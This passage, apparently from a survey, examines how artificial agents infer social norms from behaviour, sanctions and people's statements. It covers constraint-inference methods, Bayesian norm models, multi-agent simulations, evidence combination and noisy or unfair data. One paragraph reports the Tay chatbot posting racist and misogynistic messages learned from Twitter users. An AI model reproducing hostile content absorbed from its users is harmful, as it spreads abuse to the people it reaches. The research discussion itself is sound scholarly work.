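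With real people, researchers have to find out what the preferences are. The researchers had 16 volunteers walk around an obstacle on the floor. They estimated how people prefer to walk from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The program then detected something in the middle of the floor, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly marked three others.

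Comparing behaviour before and after a change is probably the best way to identify preferences, because if people start taking a detour, something new must explain it. But an observer who is new to a library, for example, seldom has records from before a rule was introduced. The detour may also be due to an obstacle rather than a norm, and Scobee and Sastry treat a speed limit and a weak engine as the same kind of constraint on a car. Knowing what people want therefore helps an observer judge whether they avoid an action because they don't want to take it, but not whether an action they do want to take is impossible or forbidden.

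Like Oren and Meneguzzi's basic algorithm, the program drops a ban if even one observed trip breaks it, including a trip that was a legitimate exception. It could keep a ban on the archive by treating "in the archive with the stairs open" and "in the archive with the stairs closed" as separate states and forbidding only the first, but this would double the number of states. The program can combine constraints only by adding more bans, so it can't learn a general rule and then subtract an exception.

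### Continuous movement and risky choices

A grid suits a floor made of squares, but a swinging arm can be in infinitely many positions. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) describes a way to divide a continuous system into a table of cells, and reports that constraints inferred for a simulated pendulum carried over well to the original system. With ten intervals per measurement, the pendulum's two measurements would give 100 cells, while a robot with 113 measurements would need 10¹¹³ cells.

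Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network that gives each combination of situation and action a score from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). Training repeats three steps:

1. An agent learns to earn as much of the known reward as possible while avoiding what the network currently forbids.
2. The program compares the agent's behaviour with that of demonstrators who obey the true constraints.
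3. The network lowers its scores for things the agent does and the demonstrators don't. A penalty on low scores discourages it from forbidding more than it needs to.

In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant earned points for moving away from its start, and a hidden rule barred it from going more than three units backwards. The agent learned to do about as well as the demonstrators. Ant has 113 measurements, but the rule depended on only one, its position along a line. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method can ignore irrelevant measurements than that it can learn complicated rules.

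The researchers then gave the constraints learned from Ant to a simpler robot with a different goal, and to an Ant with two disabled legs. This is a useful test because a norm should still apply to someone with other aims, while a preference needn't. Both robots performed as well as agents that were given the rule. Another method, which had copied the original demonstrators equally well, did much worse. Its robots broke no rules but earned less reward than robots that ignored the rules, because its constraints ruled out too many acceptable actions, giving it high precision but low recall for permitted behaviour.

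For the simpler robot, the researchers trained the network on position alone, since the two robots shared no other measurements. Someone therefore has to know which facts a shared rule could depend on. The network also scores only the current situation and action, so a rule such as "after the café, stay out of the rare books room" would work only if the description of the situation recorded the café visit. The network could learn that shouting is fine during an alarm if demonstrators had shouted during alarms, but it would store this in its scores, not as a rule with an exception that a person could read.

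People may also avoid something because it is risky. A walker who keeps off an icy path might be afraid of slipping, and an observer who ignored this could infer a ban. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the approach to uncertain outcomes and calculated the demonstrator's tolerance of risk together with the likelihood of a constraint. This accounts for risk tolerance, which a simple list of costs would leave out, but not for a preference about the smell of old paper.

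### Watching people who want different things

A taste can belong to one person, but a norm applies across a group. This gives an observer a way forward even without knowing anyone's tastes. Imagine that half of all readers dislike the archive and never use it, while the other half always do. If the library had a rule against entering, 95% of readers would stay out. The same number of trips can then be very different evidence:

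| Observation | Probability without a rule | Probability with a rule | Odds for a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader avoids the archive ten times | 50% | 95% | 1.9 to 1 |
| Ten readers avoid it once each | 0.1% | 60% | 613 to 1 |

The calculation for the ten readers assumes that their tastes are independent. If there were a 10% chance that the archive smelled bad enough to repel everyone, the odds would fall from 613 to about 6. Watching more readers who would be repelled by the same smell wouldn't help. The observer would need to see whether someone with a strong reason to use the archive, such as a reader who is late or one who loves old books, also stays out.

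Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, proposed that ordinary people reason about norms in roughly this way. Their model has two people. An actor decides whether to return a tray after a meal, and a judge who sees the actor leave it decides whether to object. Each has a private desire, but the same norm can influence both of them. The probability of the norm N after the actor's choice A₁ and the judge's response A₂ is

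p(N | A₁, A₂) ∝ p(N) × Σ p(D₁ | N) p(D₂ | N) p(A₁ | D₁, N) p(A₂ | D₂, N),

where D₁ and D₂ are the two desires and the sum runs over all their combinations. The observer never has to decide what either person wants, because the sum allows for every possibility.

The researchers compared several versions of the model. In the full version, norms affect what people want as well as what they do. In another, desires don't depend on norms. In a third, norms affect behaviour only by changing desires. Two simpler versions omit norms and desires respectively.

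They tested the versions on 200 Americans, who read one story about returning a tray and another about dropping litter. Some participants supplied the ingredients of the formula. For instance, they judged how likely someone was to return a tray if a norm required it but the person didn't want to. Others judged how likely the norm and the desires were, given what the characters did. The researchers put the ingredients into each version of the model and compared its answers with the second set of judgements:

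| Version of the model | Correlation, tray story | Correlation, litter story |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Desires independent of norms | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms act only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the full version of the model, which had the highest average correlation. The tray story doesn't support that choice, since the full version did no better there than a model without norms. The litter story separates the versions more clearly, perhaps because a ban on littering conflicts with what people find convenient. The participants' assumptions about norms are better evidence than the correlations, which seem to be calculated from only eight average judgements per story. Participants thought that norms change what people want and also affect what people do when their desires stay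 the same. Before anyone in the story had acted, many participants already felt sure that the norm existed, which left little room to measure how they learned it.

Participants thought a norm against littering was less likely after the actor dropped litter, and more likely again if an onlooker asked him to pick it up. But they also became more confident that the onlooker personally wanted the litter gone. Someone who rebukes another person may therefore be enforcing a norm or expressing a preference. NormGym avoids this uncertainty by marking every violation.

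The model has one norm, which either exists or doesn't, and no way to represent circumstances. Dropping a newspaper to help an injured cyclist would therefore count as evidence against the norm. Exceptions would require variables for the circumstances, and considering k norms together would require summing over 2ᵏ combinations of them as well as everyone's desires.

### Agents that take shared norms for granted

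Tan Zhi-Xuan, who worked on this model and on the robot that learned about ownership, later applied the idea to a larger simulated world with Ninell Oldenburg. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024), agents pick apples in orchards beside a river. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirty. Each agent has a marked territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". The norms included keeping away from apples on other agents' land, a cleaner's duty to clean the river once it is more than 30% polluted, and a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples.

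Each agent assumes that the others know and mostly follow a shared set of norms, so it treats an act against self-interest, such as passing up an apple, as some evidence of a norm. It calculates each action's value with and without a candidate norm, then uses a softmax to turn those values into the probability of the observed action in each case.

In the experiments, an apple is worth 1 and breaking a prohibition costs 1. Suppose an agent can either take an apple from a neighbour's land or stay put, and the small cost of moving is ignored. If no norm forbids taking the apple, doing so has a net value of 1, and the agent takes it with probability 0.73. If a norm does forbid it, the net value is zero and the probability is 0.5. The learner therefore multiplies its odds that the norm exists by 0.5 ÷ 0.27, or 1.9, each time the agent holds back, and by 0.5 ÷ 0.73, or 0.7, each time the agent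 takes the apple. The learner starts with a 5% belief in each norm and adopts a norm when that belief reaches 95%, so it would need to see the agent hold back ten times in a row.

One theft or one legitimate exception therefore has little effect on what the learner infers, whereas a single exception would eliminate a constraint in Scobee and Sastry's program. But the calculation still depends on knowing how much the agents value apples. All the agents valued them equally, and the learner revised its beliefs about norms but not about anyone's desires. The general theory allows for different desires, but the experiments don't test whether the learner could handle an agent that simply disliked apples.

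The researchers generated 68 candidate norms by combining a few facts and thresholds. Some exceptions can be written as extra conditions. For example, one candidate forbids taking an apple with fewer than three others around it, and another applies the same ban only on other agents' land, which exempts the owner. The list has no general way to express "unless". Because 68 candidates make about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets, the learner evaluates each norm as if it were the only one.

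A newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five norms for 300 steps, and its results were averaged over 13 runs. Precision here is the share of adopted norms that were true, and recall is the share of true norms that the newcomer adopted, so neither measure is comparable with scores based on behaviour.

| Steps watched | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 47% | 25% |
| 150 | 43% | 57% |
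| 225 | 34% | 79% |
| 300 | 32% | 83% |

The newcomer found most of the norms quickly. Oldenburg and Tan contrast its 300 steps with the millions that agents need when they learn norms by trial and error, although the newcomer started with a list of candidate norms and a model of the world. But the longer it watched, the larger the share of its adopted norms that were false, reaching about two in three by the end.

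Some of the false norms overlapped with true ones. If cleaners must act when the river is 30% polluted, they must also act when it is 40% polluted, and a learner that considers each norm alone has no reason to drop the redundant version. Other false norms came from regularities in the environment. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody moved about while it was more than 55% polluted, and the newcomer concluded that moving then was forbidden. The newcomer also underestimated a true norm, the farmer's duty to pay. Its belief in this norm averaged only 40%, because farmers had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed.

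Norms for particular roles were also harder to pass on. In another experiment, six agents had limited lifespans, and newcomers replaced those that died. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the role-specific obligations died out even when agents lived for 600. A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from, while every agent demonstrated the prohibitions. Agents also reconsidered which norms to follow every ten steps, so they sometimes abandoned a duty halfway through, which left others with less evidence that it existed.

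### Converging on a norm that didn't exist

Oldenburg and Tan also put three learners together with no experienced agents and no norms in force. Each learner tried out possible norms, and it more often tried the ones it thought more probable. A learner that happened to stand still while facing east gave the others a little evidence of a rule against moving east. They became slightly more likely to try the rule, which gave the first learner evidence for it in return. The learners ended up strongly believing in the same norms.

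Many of these norms served no purpose. A ban on moving when the river was more than 60% polluted emerged in 8 of the 13 runs, and a ban on moving while facing east in 6. (The published table gives these as 0.61% and 0.46%, but they must be fractions, because one run in 13 is already 7.7%.)

At the start, each learner wrongly assumed that the others already knew the norms, when they were only experimenting. By the end, this belief was arguably true, since all three agents followed the rule, expected the others to follow it and treated breaking it as undesirable. A fourth agent arriving then would be right to learn the rule. But no agent punished violations, so if a norm requires enforcement, the agents had only acquired a habit that they mistook for a norm.

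This creates a problem for norm identification, which normally treats norms as facts that exist whether or not anyone is trying to learn them. If several newcomers join a library at once, each may mistake the others' cautious guesses for local custom. A newcomer should therefore give less weight to the behaviour of other recent arrivals, but it can't do this if it assumes that everyone already knows the norms.

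### Whose norm is it?

If a library visitor resolves to take the stairs for exercise, that rule applies only to her. Other rules apply to a group, such as library staff, or to everyone. An observer that assumes a rule covers too many people will see many exceptions, because some of those people never had to comply. If it assumes the rule covers too few, the observer may break a rule that also applies to it.

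Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020), in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, studied how people choose between a narrow rule and a broad one. They showed 480 adults an imaginary island with about 100 inhabitants, divided into Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants saw four ribbon-wearers from one group, each labelled as breaking the rule, and then judged whether other individuals were breaking it.

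If the rule applies to everyone, it would be a coincidence for all four offenders to come from a small minority. Under the researchers' model, the probability of seeing n particular violations is (1 ÷ size)ⁿ, where size is the number of ribbon-wearers the rule covers. For a group that makes up 20% of the island, four violations favour the narrow rule by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. Participants moved in the direction that the model predicts:

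| Offenders' group as a share of the island | Odds for a narrow rule from the evidence | Participants who applied the rule to the other group | Participants who applied it to a visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 39% | 48% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 48% | 53% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 71% | 72% |

The visitor, a purple and spiky "Zorg", belonged to neither group. On an island with only one group, participants mostly assumed the rule covered outsiders too.

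Partington and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to a bias towards broad rules, but no single strength of bias fits all the results. If we treat the share of participants who inferred each kind of rule as a probability, participants must have initially favoured a broad rule by about 250 to 1 when the group made up 20% of the island, 10 to 1 at 50%, and 2 to 1 at 80%. Participants may have started with very different expectations, or given the sample less weight than the model does. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that people consider a group's size when deciding whom a rule binds.

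Participants also knew from the start that the island had rules, and they learned from the labels which ribbons were violations. Without the labels, they would have had no evidence of a rule, because ribbons were equally common in both groups.

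## What happens when the people observed or consulted make mistakes?

In the island experiment of Partington and colleagues, every label was correct. A newcomer to a real group can't count on that, because people can mislead it in four ways:

- The people it watches make slips or break norms on purpose. A reader forgets to silence her phone.
- Onlookers punish the wrong person or the wrong act. A visitor with a grudge against students scolds them for using the lift.
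- Whoever prepares the data gets something wrong. A librarian marks a permitted shout as forbidden, a log leaves out half the fire alarms, or a user starts with a norm that nobody holds.
- A whole group shares a bad practice. Readers sit through alarms in silence, or keep a rule that is unfair to some of them.

Collecting more data helps if the mistakes are independent. Suppose each reader has a 20% chance of being wrong about whether the library allows drinks. If their errors are independent, a majority of 11 readers will be wrong only about 1% of the time. But if they all rely on one sign, which has a 20% chance of being out of date, asking 11 readers is no better than asking one.

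A learner that treats those 11 readers as independent will also be far too confident. Each answer favours a rule by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4 to 1, so the learner will take 11 matching answers as evidence of 4¹¹, or about 4 million to 1. Because the answers all come from one sign, together they provide evidence of only 4 to 1.

### Misjudging the compliance rate

A learner's own assumptions can have the same effect as a shared error, because they affect how it interprets every observation. For example, in the graph where travellers can get from a to d only through b or c, they use each road half the time if there is no norm. In Cranefield and colleagues' method, ignoring sanctions, each trip through c multiplies the odds of the norm "do not go to b after a" by 1 + p, where p is the compliance rate, and each trip through b multiplies them by 1 − p.

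Suppose that 17 of 20 trips go through c and 3 go through b. Together they multiply the odds by (1 + p)¹⁷ × (1 − p)³:

| Assumed compliance rate | Factor for each trip through c | Factor for each trip through b | Factor for all 20 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 223 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The same trips are strong evidence for the norm if the assumed rate is 0.7, but evidence against it if the assumed rate is 0.99. At 0.99, only one trip in 200 should go through b if the norm holds, so three in 20 fit free choice better. Watching longer makes the error worse. After 200 trips in the same proportions, a learner that assumes 0.99 would divide the odds of the norm by about 1.6 billion.

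Assuming too little compliance does less harm. If everyone obeys the norm and all 20 trips go through c, a learner that assumes a compliance rate of 0.7 still multiplies the odds in favour of the norm by about 41,000. The correct rate would raise the odds further, but the conclusion would be the same.

The learner could estimate the rate from the trips. The best-fitting value is (17 − 3) ÷ 20, or 0.7, which gives the factor of 223. But a learner that always uses the best-fitting rate can never find evidence against a norm. If the trips split evenly between the two roads, it will set the rate to zero. A norm that nobody deliberately follows predicts the same trips as no norm, so the odds won't change.

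A fairer approach is to average the factor over all rates from 0 to 1, treating each as equally likely beforehand. The 17 trips through c and 3 through b then multiply the odds by about 88, while an even split would multiply them by 0.27.

In their study of international norms, Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield estimated the rate by counting all apparent compliance. For the 20 trips, their formula gives 18 ÷ 22, or 0.82, which is too high because it includes travellers who would have gone through c anyway. The factor is then about 156, so the overestimate makes little difference here.

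None of these estimates explains why people avoid b. If there is no norm and travellers choose c 85% of the time because they prefer it, the learner will conclude that 70% of them are obeying a norm. It could instead estimate the compliance rate from norms it already knows, although people may obey some norms more often than others.

### Mistaken and spiteful sanctions

Cranefield and colleagues' method allows for occasional punishments of acts that break no norm. It therefore copes better with onlookers who make random mistakes than with a visitor who has a grudge and always rebukes the same innocent act.

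A spiteful rebuke is most misleading in groups that seldom punish violations. If people punish nearly all violations, as in Cranefield and colleagues' simulations, two unpunished uses of the lift are enough to outweigh one spiteful rebuke. If they punish only one violation in ten, it takes 23 unpunished uses.

The visitor may also sincerely think that healthy young people ought to take the stairs. Alcaraz warns that some norm-mining methods can't distinguish such personal norms from those of the whole society. A learner could record who issued each rebuke and give less weight to repeated rebukes from one person. Asking a neighbour, as the agents of Savarimuthu and colleagues do, would also help, provided the neighbour doesn't share the grudge.

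### Conflicting evidence and missing evidence

If a learner says that a norm has a 50% chance of being real, it may have heard from a hundred people who were evenly divided, or from nobody. Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence from the 1960s and 1970s, separates the two cases by using two numbers. Belief is the total weight of evidence that supports a claim. Plausibility is 1 minus the weight of evidence for its denial. With no evidence, the interval from belief to plausibility runs from 0 to 1. (A Bayesian learner can make a similar distinction by keeping a probability distribution over the share of people who accept the norm.)

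Suppose one witness gives a weight of 0.6 to a norm and leaves the remaining 0.4 undecided. Another gives 0.5 to the denial of that norm and leaves 0.5 undecided. Dempster's rule for combining them multiplies the weights:

| | Second witness denies the norm (0.5) | Second witness is undecided (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First witness supports the norm (0.6) | Contradiction: 0.30 | Norm: 0.30 |
| First witness is undecided (0.4) | No norm: 0.20 | Undecided: 0.20 |

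The rule discards the contradiction and divides the other weights by their sum, 0.70. This leaves 0.43 for the norm, 0.29 against it and 0.29 undecided. Belief is 0.43 and plausibility is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, so the interval runs from 0.43 to 0.71.

Discarding contradictions can produce absurd results when witnesses strongly disagree, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out. Suppose one librarian is 99% sure that visitors must take off their shoes in the children's corner, and another is 99% sure that they must keep them on. Both give the remaining 1% to the possibility that visitors may choose. Only this possibility is consistent with both librarians' accounts, so Dempster's rule makes it certain, although both thought it very unlikely.

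One remedy is for the learner to keep some doubt about every witness. If it reserves a weight of 0.1 for "undecided" in each librarian's testimony, the combined result is 47% for each of the conflicting rules, 1% for free choice and 5% for undecided. Another remedy is to average the evidence, which gives each conflicting rule 49.5%.

In 2017, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, chose a form of averaging. Their learner attaches an interval to each norm in each context, so talking can have one interval in a library and another in a boardroom. After each piece of evidence, it calculates

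new value = p₁ × old value + p₂ × value from the new evidence,

where p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. It does this for both belief and plausibility. If p₂ is 0.1, someone who says that talking is allowed changes an interval of 0 to 1 into 0.1 to 1. Someone who then says that it isn't allowed changes the interval to 0.09 to 0.9. Each clear answer shrinks the interval by 10%, whether or not it agrees with earlier ones. The width thus shows how much evidence the learner has, and the position shows which way the evidence points.

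### Norms learned from people's answers

The learner's data came from two experiments with photographs of everyday scenes. In one, 100 people listed actions that were allowed, forbidden or expected in each scene. In the other, 360 people judged the seven actions the first group mentioned most often for a scene, and seven from the lists for other scenes.

People's answers depended strongly on the context. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, report that participants accepted 97.2% of permissions listed for the same scene but only 66.1% of those from elsewhere. For the library, the figures were 99% and 43%. Averaging norms over contexts would therefore discard much of what people know about those norms.

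To test the learner, Sarathy and colleagues simulated two agents walking from a library into a boardroom, with participants' answers serving as observations. One agent always knew which room it was in. The other was unsure near the doorway and counted what it observed there partly towards both rooms. Some of their final intervals were:

| Action | Participants who said it was allowed | Agent that knew the room | Agent unsure near the doorway |
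|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | 0.27–0.64 | 0.57–0.78 |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | 0.62–1.00 | 0.69–0.91 |
| Walking in the library | 91% | 0.57–0.94 | 0.45–0.67 |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | 0.21–0.57 | 0.33–0.55 |
| Drinking in the library | No data | 0–1 | 0.29–0.89 |

The final intervals of the agent that knew the room contained the participants' average wherever there were data. Mistaking the context made the unsure agent more confident but less accurate. Its intervals were narrower because it used some observations twice, and they missed the average for all four actions with data, though only just for walking in the boardroom. It also acquired evidence about drinking in the library, although nobody had supplied any.

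The experiment doesn't test how well the learner copes with people's mistakes. It treats all participants as equally reliable and uses their average answer as the standard. Participants split 42% to 58% on talking in the library. They may disagree about the norm or may have imagined different volumes of talk, and the interval can't show which.

The data were also judgements about actions, although the method is meant for observed behaviour too. The method counts someone who keeps quiet in a library as endorsing quiet, so a child who runs between the shelves counts as endorsing running. The learner can give the child less weight, but someone has to decide how much less. In the later paper *Learning Context-Sensitive Norms under Uncertainty*, Sarathy (2019) continued to study learning from varied sources and argued that programming norms in advance isn't enough, because they can change as agents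 join and leave a society.

### When speakers don't mean what they say

Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, offers a way to set such weights when people state norms in words. People sometimes tailor what they say to who is listening, so Olson's learner weights each statement by the chance that it reflects the speaker's belief. Listeners estimate this chance by considering how often they would give their own honest opinion in the same situation.

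Suppose a regular in the library café says that phone calls are fine, and a newcomer rates this statement's reliability at 0.8. A café worker says that calls are forbidden, but his manager is standing beside him, so the newcomer rates his statement at only 0.2. The newcomer assigns the other 0.8 to "undecided", since a worker under pressure may still mean what he says. Combining the two statements with Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.76 that calls are fine, with a plausibility of 0.95.

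This approach deals with one unreliable speaker better than with several who are unreliable for the same reason. If 11 workers each say in front of the manager that calls are forbidden, and the newcomer treats their statements as independent, its belief in the prohibition rises to 1 − 0.8¹¹, or 0.91, but they may all be repeating the manager's opinion. Olson notes that one person could also flood the learner with repeated statements, and suggests that the learner may have to count only each person's most recent statement.

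Estimating reliability is harder for a machine than for a person. As Olson acknowledges, an artificial agent that has never faced pressure from a manager has no experience to draw on when estimating how often it would speak honestly. A learner that watches behaviour doesn't have to deal with insincere statements, but the people it watches may act against norms they sincerely accept.

### Wrong labels

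Suppose a librarian labels 1,000 instances of talking in the reading room. The library forbids all of them, and 100 involve students. If she accidentally marks 2% as permitted, about two of her 20 errors will involve students. An exception for students would match her labels in about two cases and contradict them in about 98, so a rule learner such as Johnston and Governatori's HeRO would reject it.

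If the librarian instead believes that students may talk, she will mark all 100 of their cases as permitted, and HeRO will learn an exception for students. The mistake won't show up when researchers test the learner on other cases she has labelled, because those labels contain the same mistake. To detect it, researchers would need labels from someone who knows the rule better.

Errors in describing a case can be just as damaging. If half the fire alarms are missing from the log, half the permitted shouts during alarms will seem to have happened on ordinary days. The learner then has less evidence for the exception and some false evidence against the rule of silence.

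There is little direct evidence of how well norm learners cope with wrong labels. Tan and colleagues gave their robot only correct verdicts, and the developers of ARIA did not address noise. FOLD's list of unexplained cases could expose accidental errors, but it wouldn't catch the librarian's mistake about students, because a consistent error looks like a genuine rule.

Olson argues that a learner that gets all its norms from other people's labels may have true beliefs only by luck, so the problem goes beyond a few bad examples. Olson borrows a test from the theory of knowledge, under which a belief is lucky if the same method would have produced a false one in many similar situations. The labellers could easily have been trolling, joking or tired, and if they had reversed their labels, the learner would have reversed its beliefs. Olson's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from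 Twitter users and posted racist and misogynistic messages. Microsoft took it down within a day.

The argument is stronger for trolls than for tired labellers, because a coordinated group can reverse a majority of the labels, while independent slips rarely will if there are enough labellers. The argument also assumes that some moral norms are true regardless of what anyone believes, which many philosophers dispute. Even without that assumption, a learner that relies entirely on one group of labellers cannot discover an error they all share.

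### Learning an unfair norm correctly

When a whole group behaves badly, a learner may infer a norm that the group does not have, or it may correctly identify a bad norm. If readers in a library stay silent during alarms only because each is afraid of making a fuss, the library may have no norm that requires silence during alarms. In that case, a learner that infers such a norm is making a factual error, which it might correct by asking readers in private what they expect of one another. But if the library does forbid cleaners to use the lift, a learner that reports this norm is correct, however unfair the norm is.

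Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, object that agents that learn from existing behaviour risk perpetuating unethical norms. How people behave doesn't show how they ought to behave. They include Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method among those that define ethical behaviour by how people behave.

The proposed remedy is to give agents maximin, the philosopher John Rawls's fairness principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. In a simulation, four agents gather berries from plots of unequal richness and can throw berries to one another. Besides its ordinary rewards, each agent gains 0.4 when it improves the position of the worst-off agent and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't. A behaviour counts as a norm when 90% of the agents share it. One such norm was to throw berries when the agent was in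 good health, had a moderate supply of berries and had a neighbour who was doing badly.

Woodgate and colleagues compared these agents with others that were rewarded for throwing berries but didn't consider who was worst off. Well-being is the number of days an agent could survive on its health and berries:

| Average result over 2,000 runs | Ordinary agents | Agents using maximin |
|---|---|---|
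| Inequality of well-being (0 means complete equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| Total well-being of all four agents | 51.5 | 59.8 |

The worst-off unsurprisingly did better, since the agents earned rewards for helping them. The higher total is more informative because it shows that this help didn't make the group worse off overall in this environment. However, the number of berries the worst-off agent ate didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

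The experiment shows how agents can create fairer norms among themselves, but the simulation began with no norms, so it doesn't show what a fair-minded newcomer would do in a group that already had an unfair norm. Someone also has to choose the ethical principle, and Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that such principles can conflict and sometimes lead to unintuitive results.

One reply to the objection is that identifying a norm doesn't commit a learner to obeying it. An anthropologist can describe a society's rules without accepting them, and people need to know an unfair rule exists before they can criticise it or help change it. A learner that excluded unfair norms would also predict people's behaviour badly.

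Olson also distinguishes learning a norm from adopting it. In Olson's proposal, an agent may learn whatever norms people hold, but it checks them against basic moral principles, such as a prohibition on harm, before acting on them. The agent therefore relies less on its teachers and more on whoever chose the principles.

The reply works only if the system separates inferring a norm from adopting it. Oldenburg and Tan's agents follow any norm they infer, and their compliance then becomes evidence for the next newcomer. If the norm were unfair, each generation would pass it on without any agent judging it to be right. A check on adoption would be harder to add to a neural network like that of Anwar and colleagues, which contains no written norm for anyone to inspect or reject.
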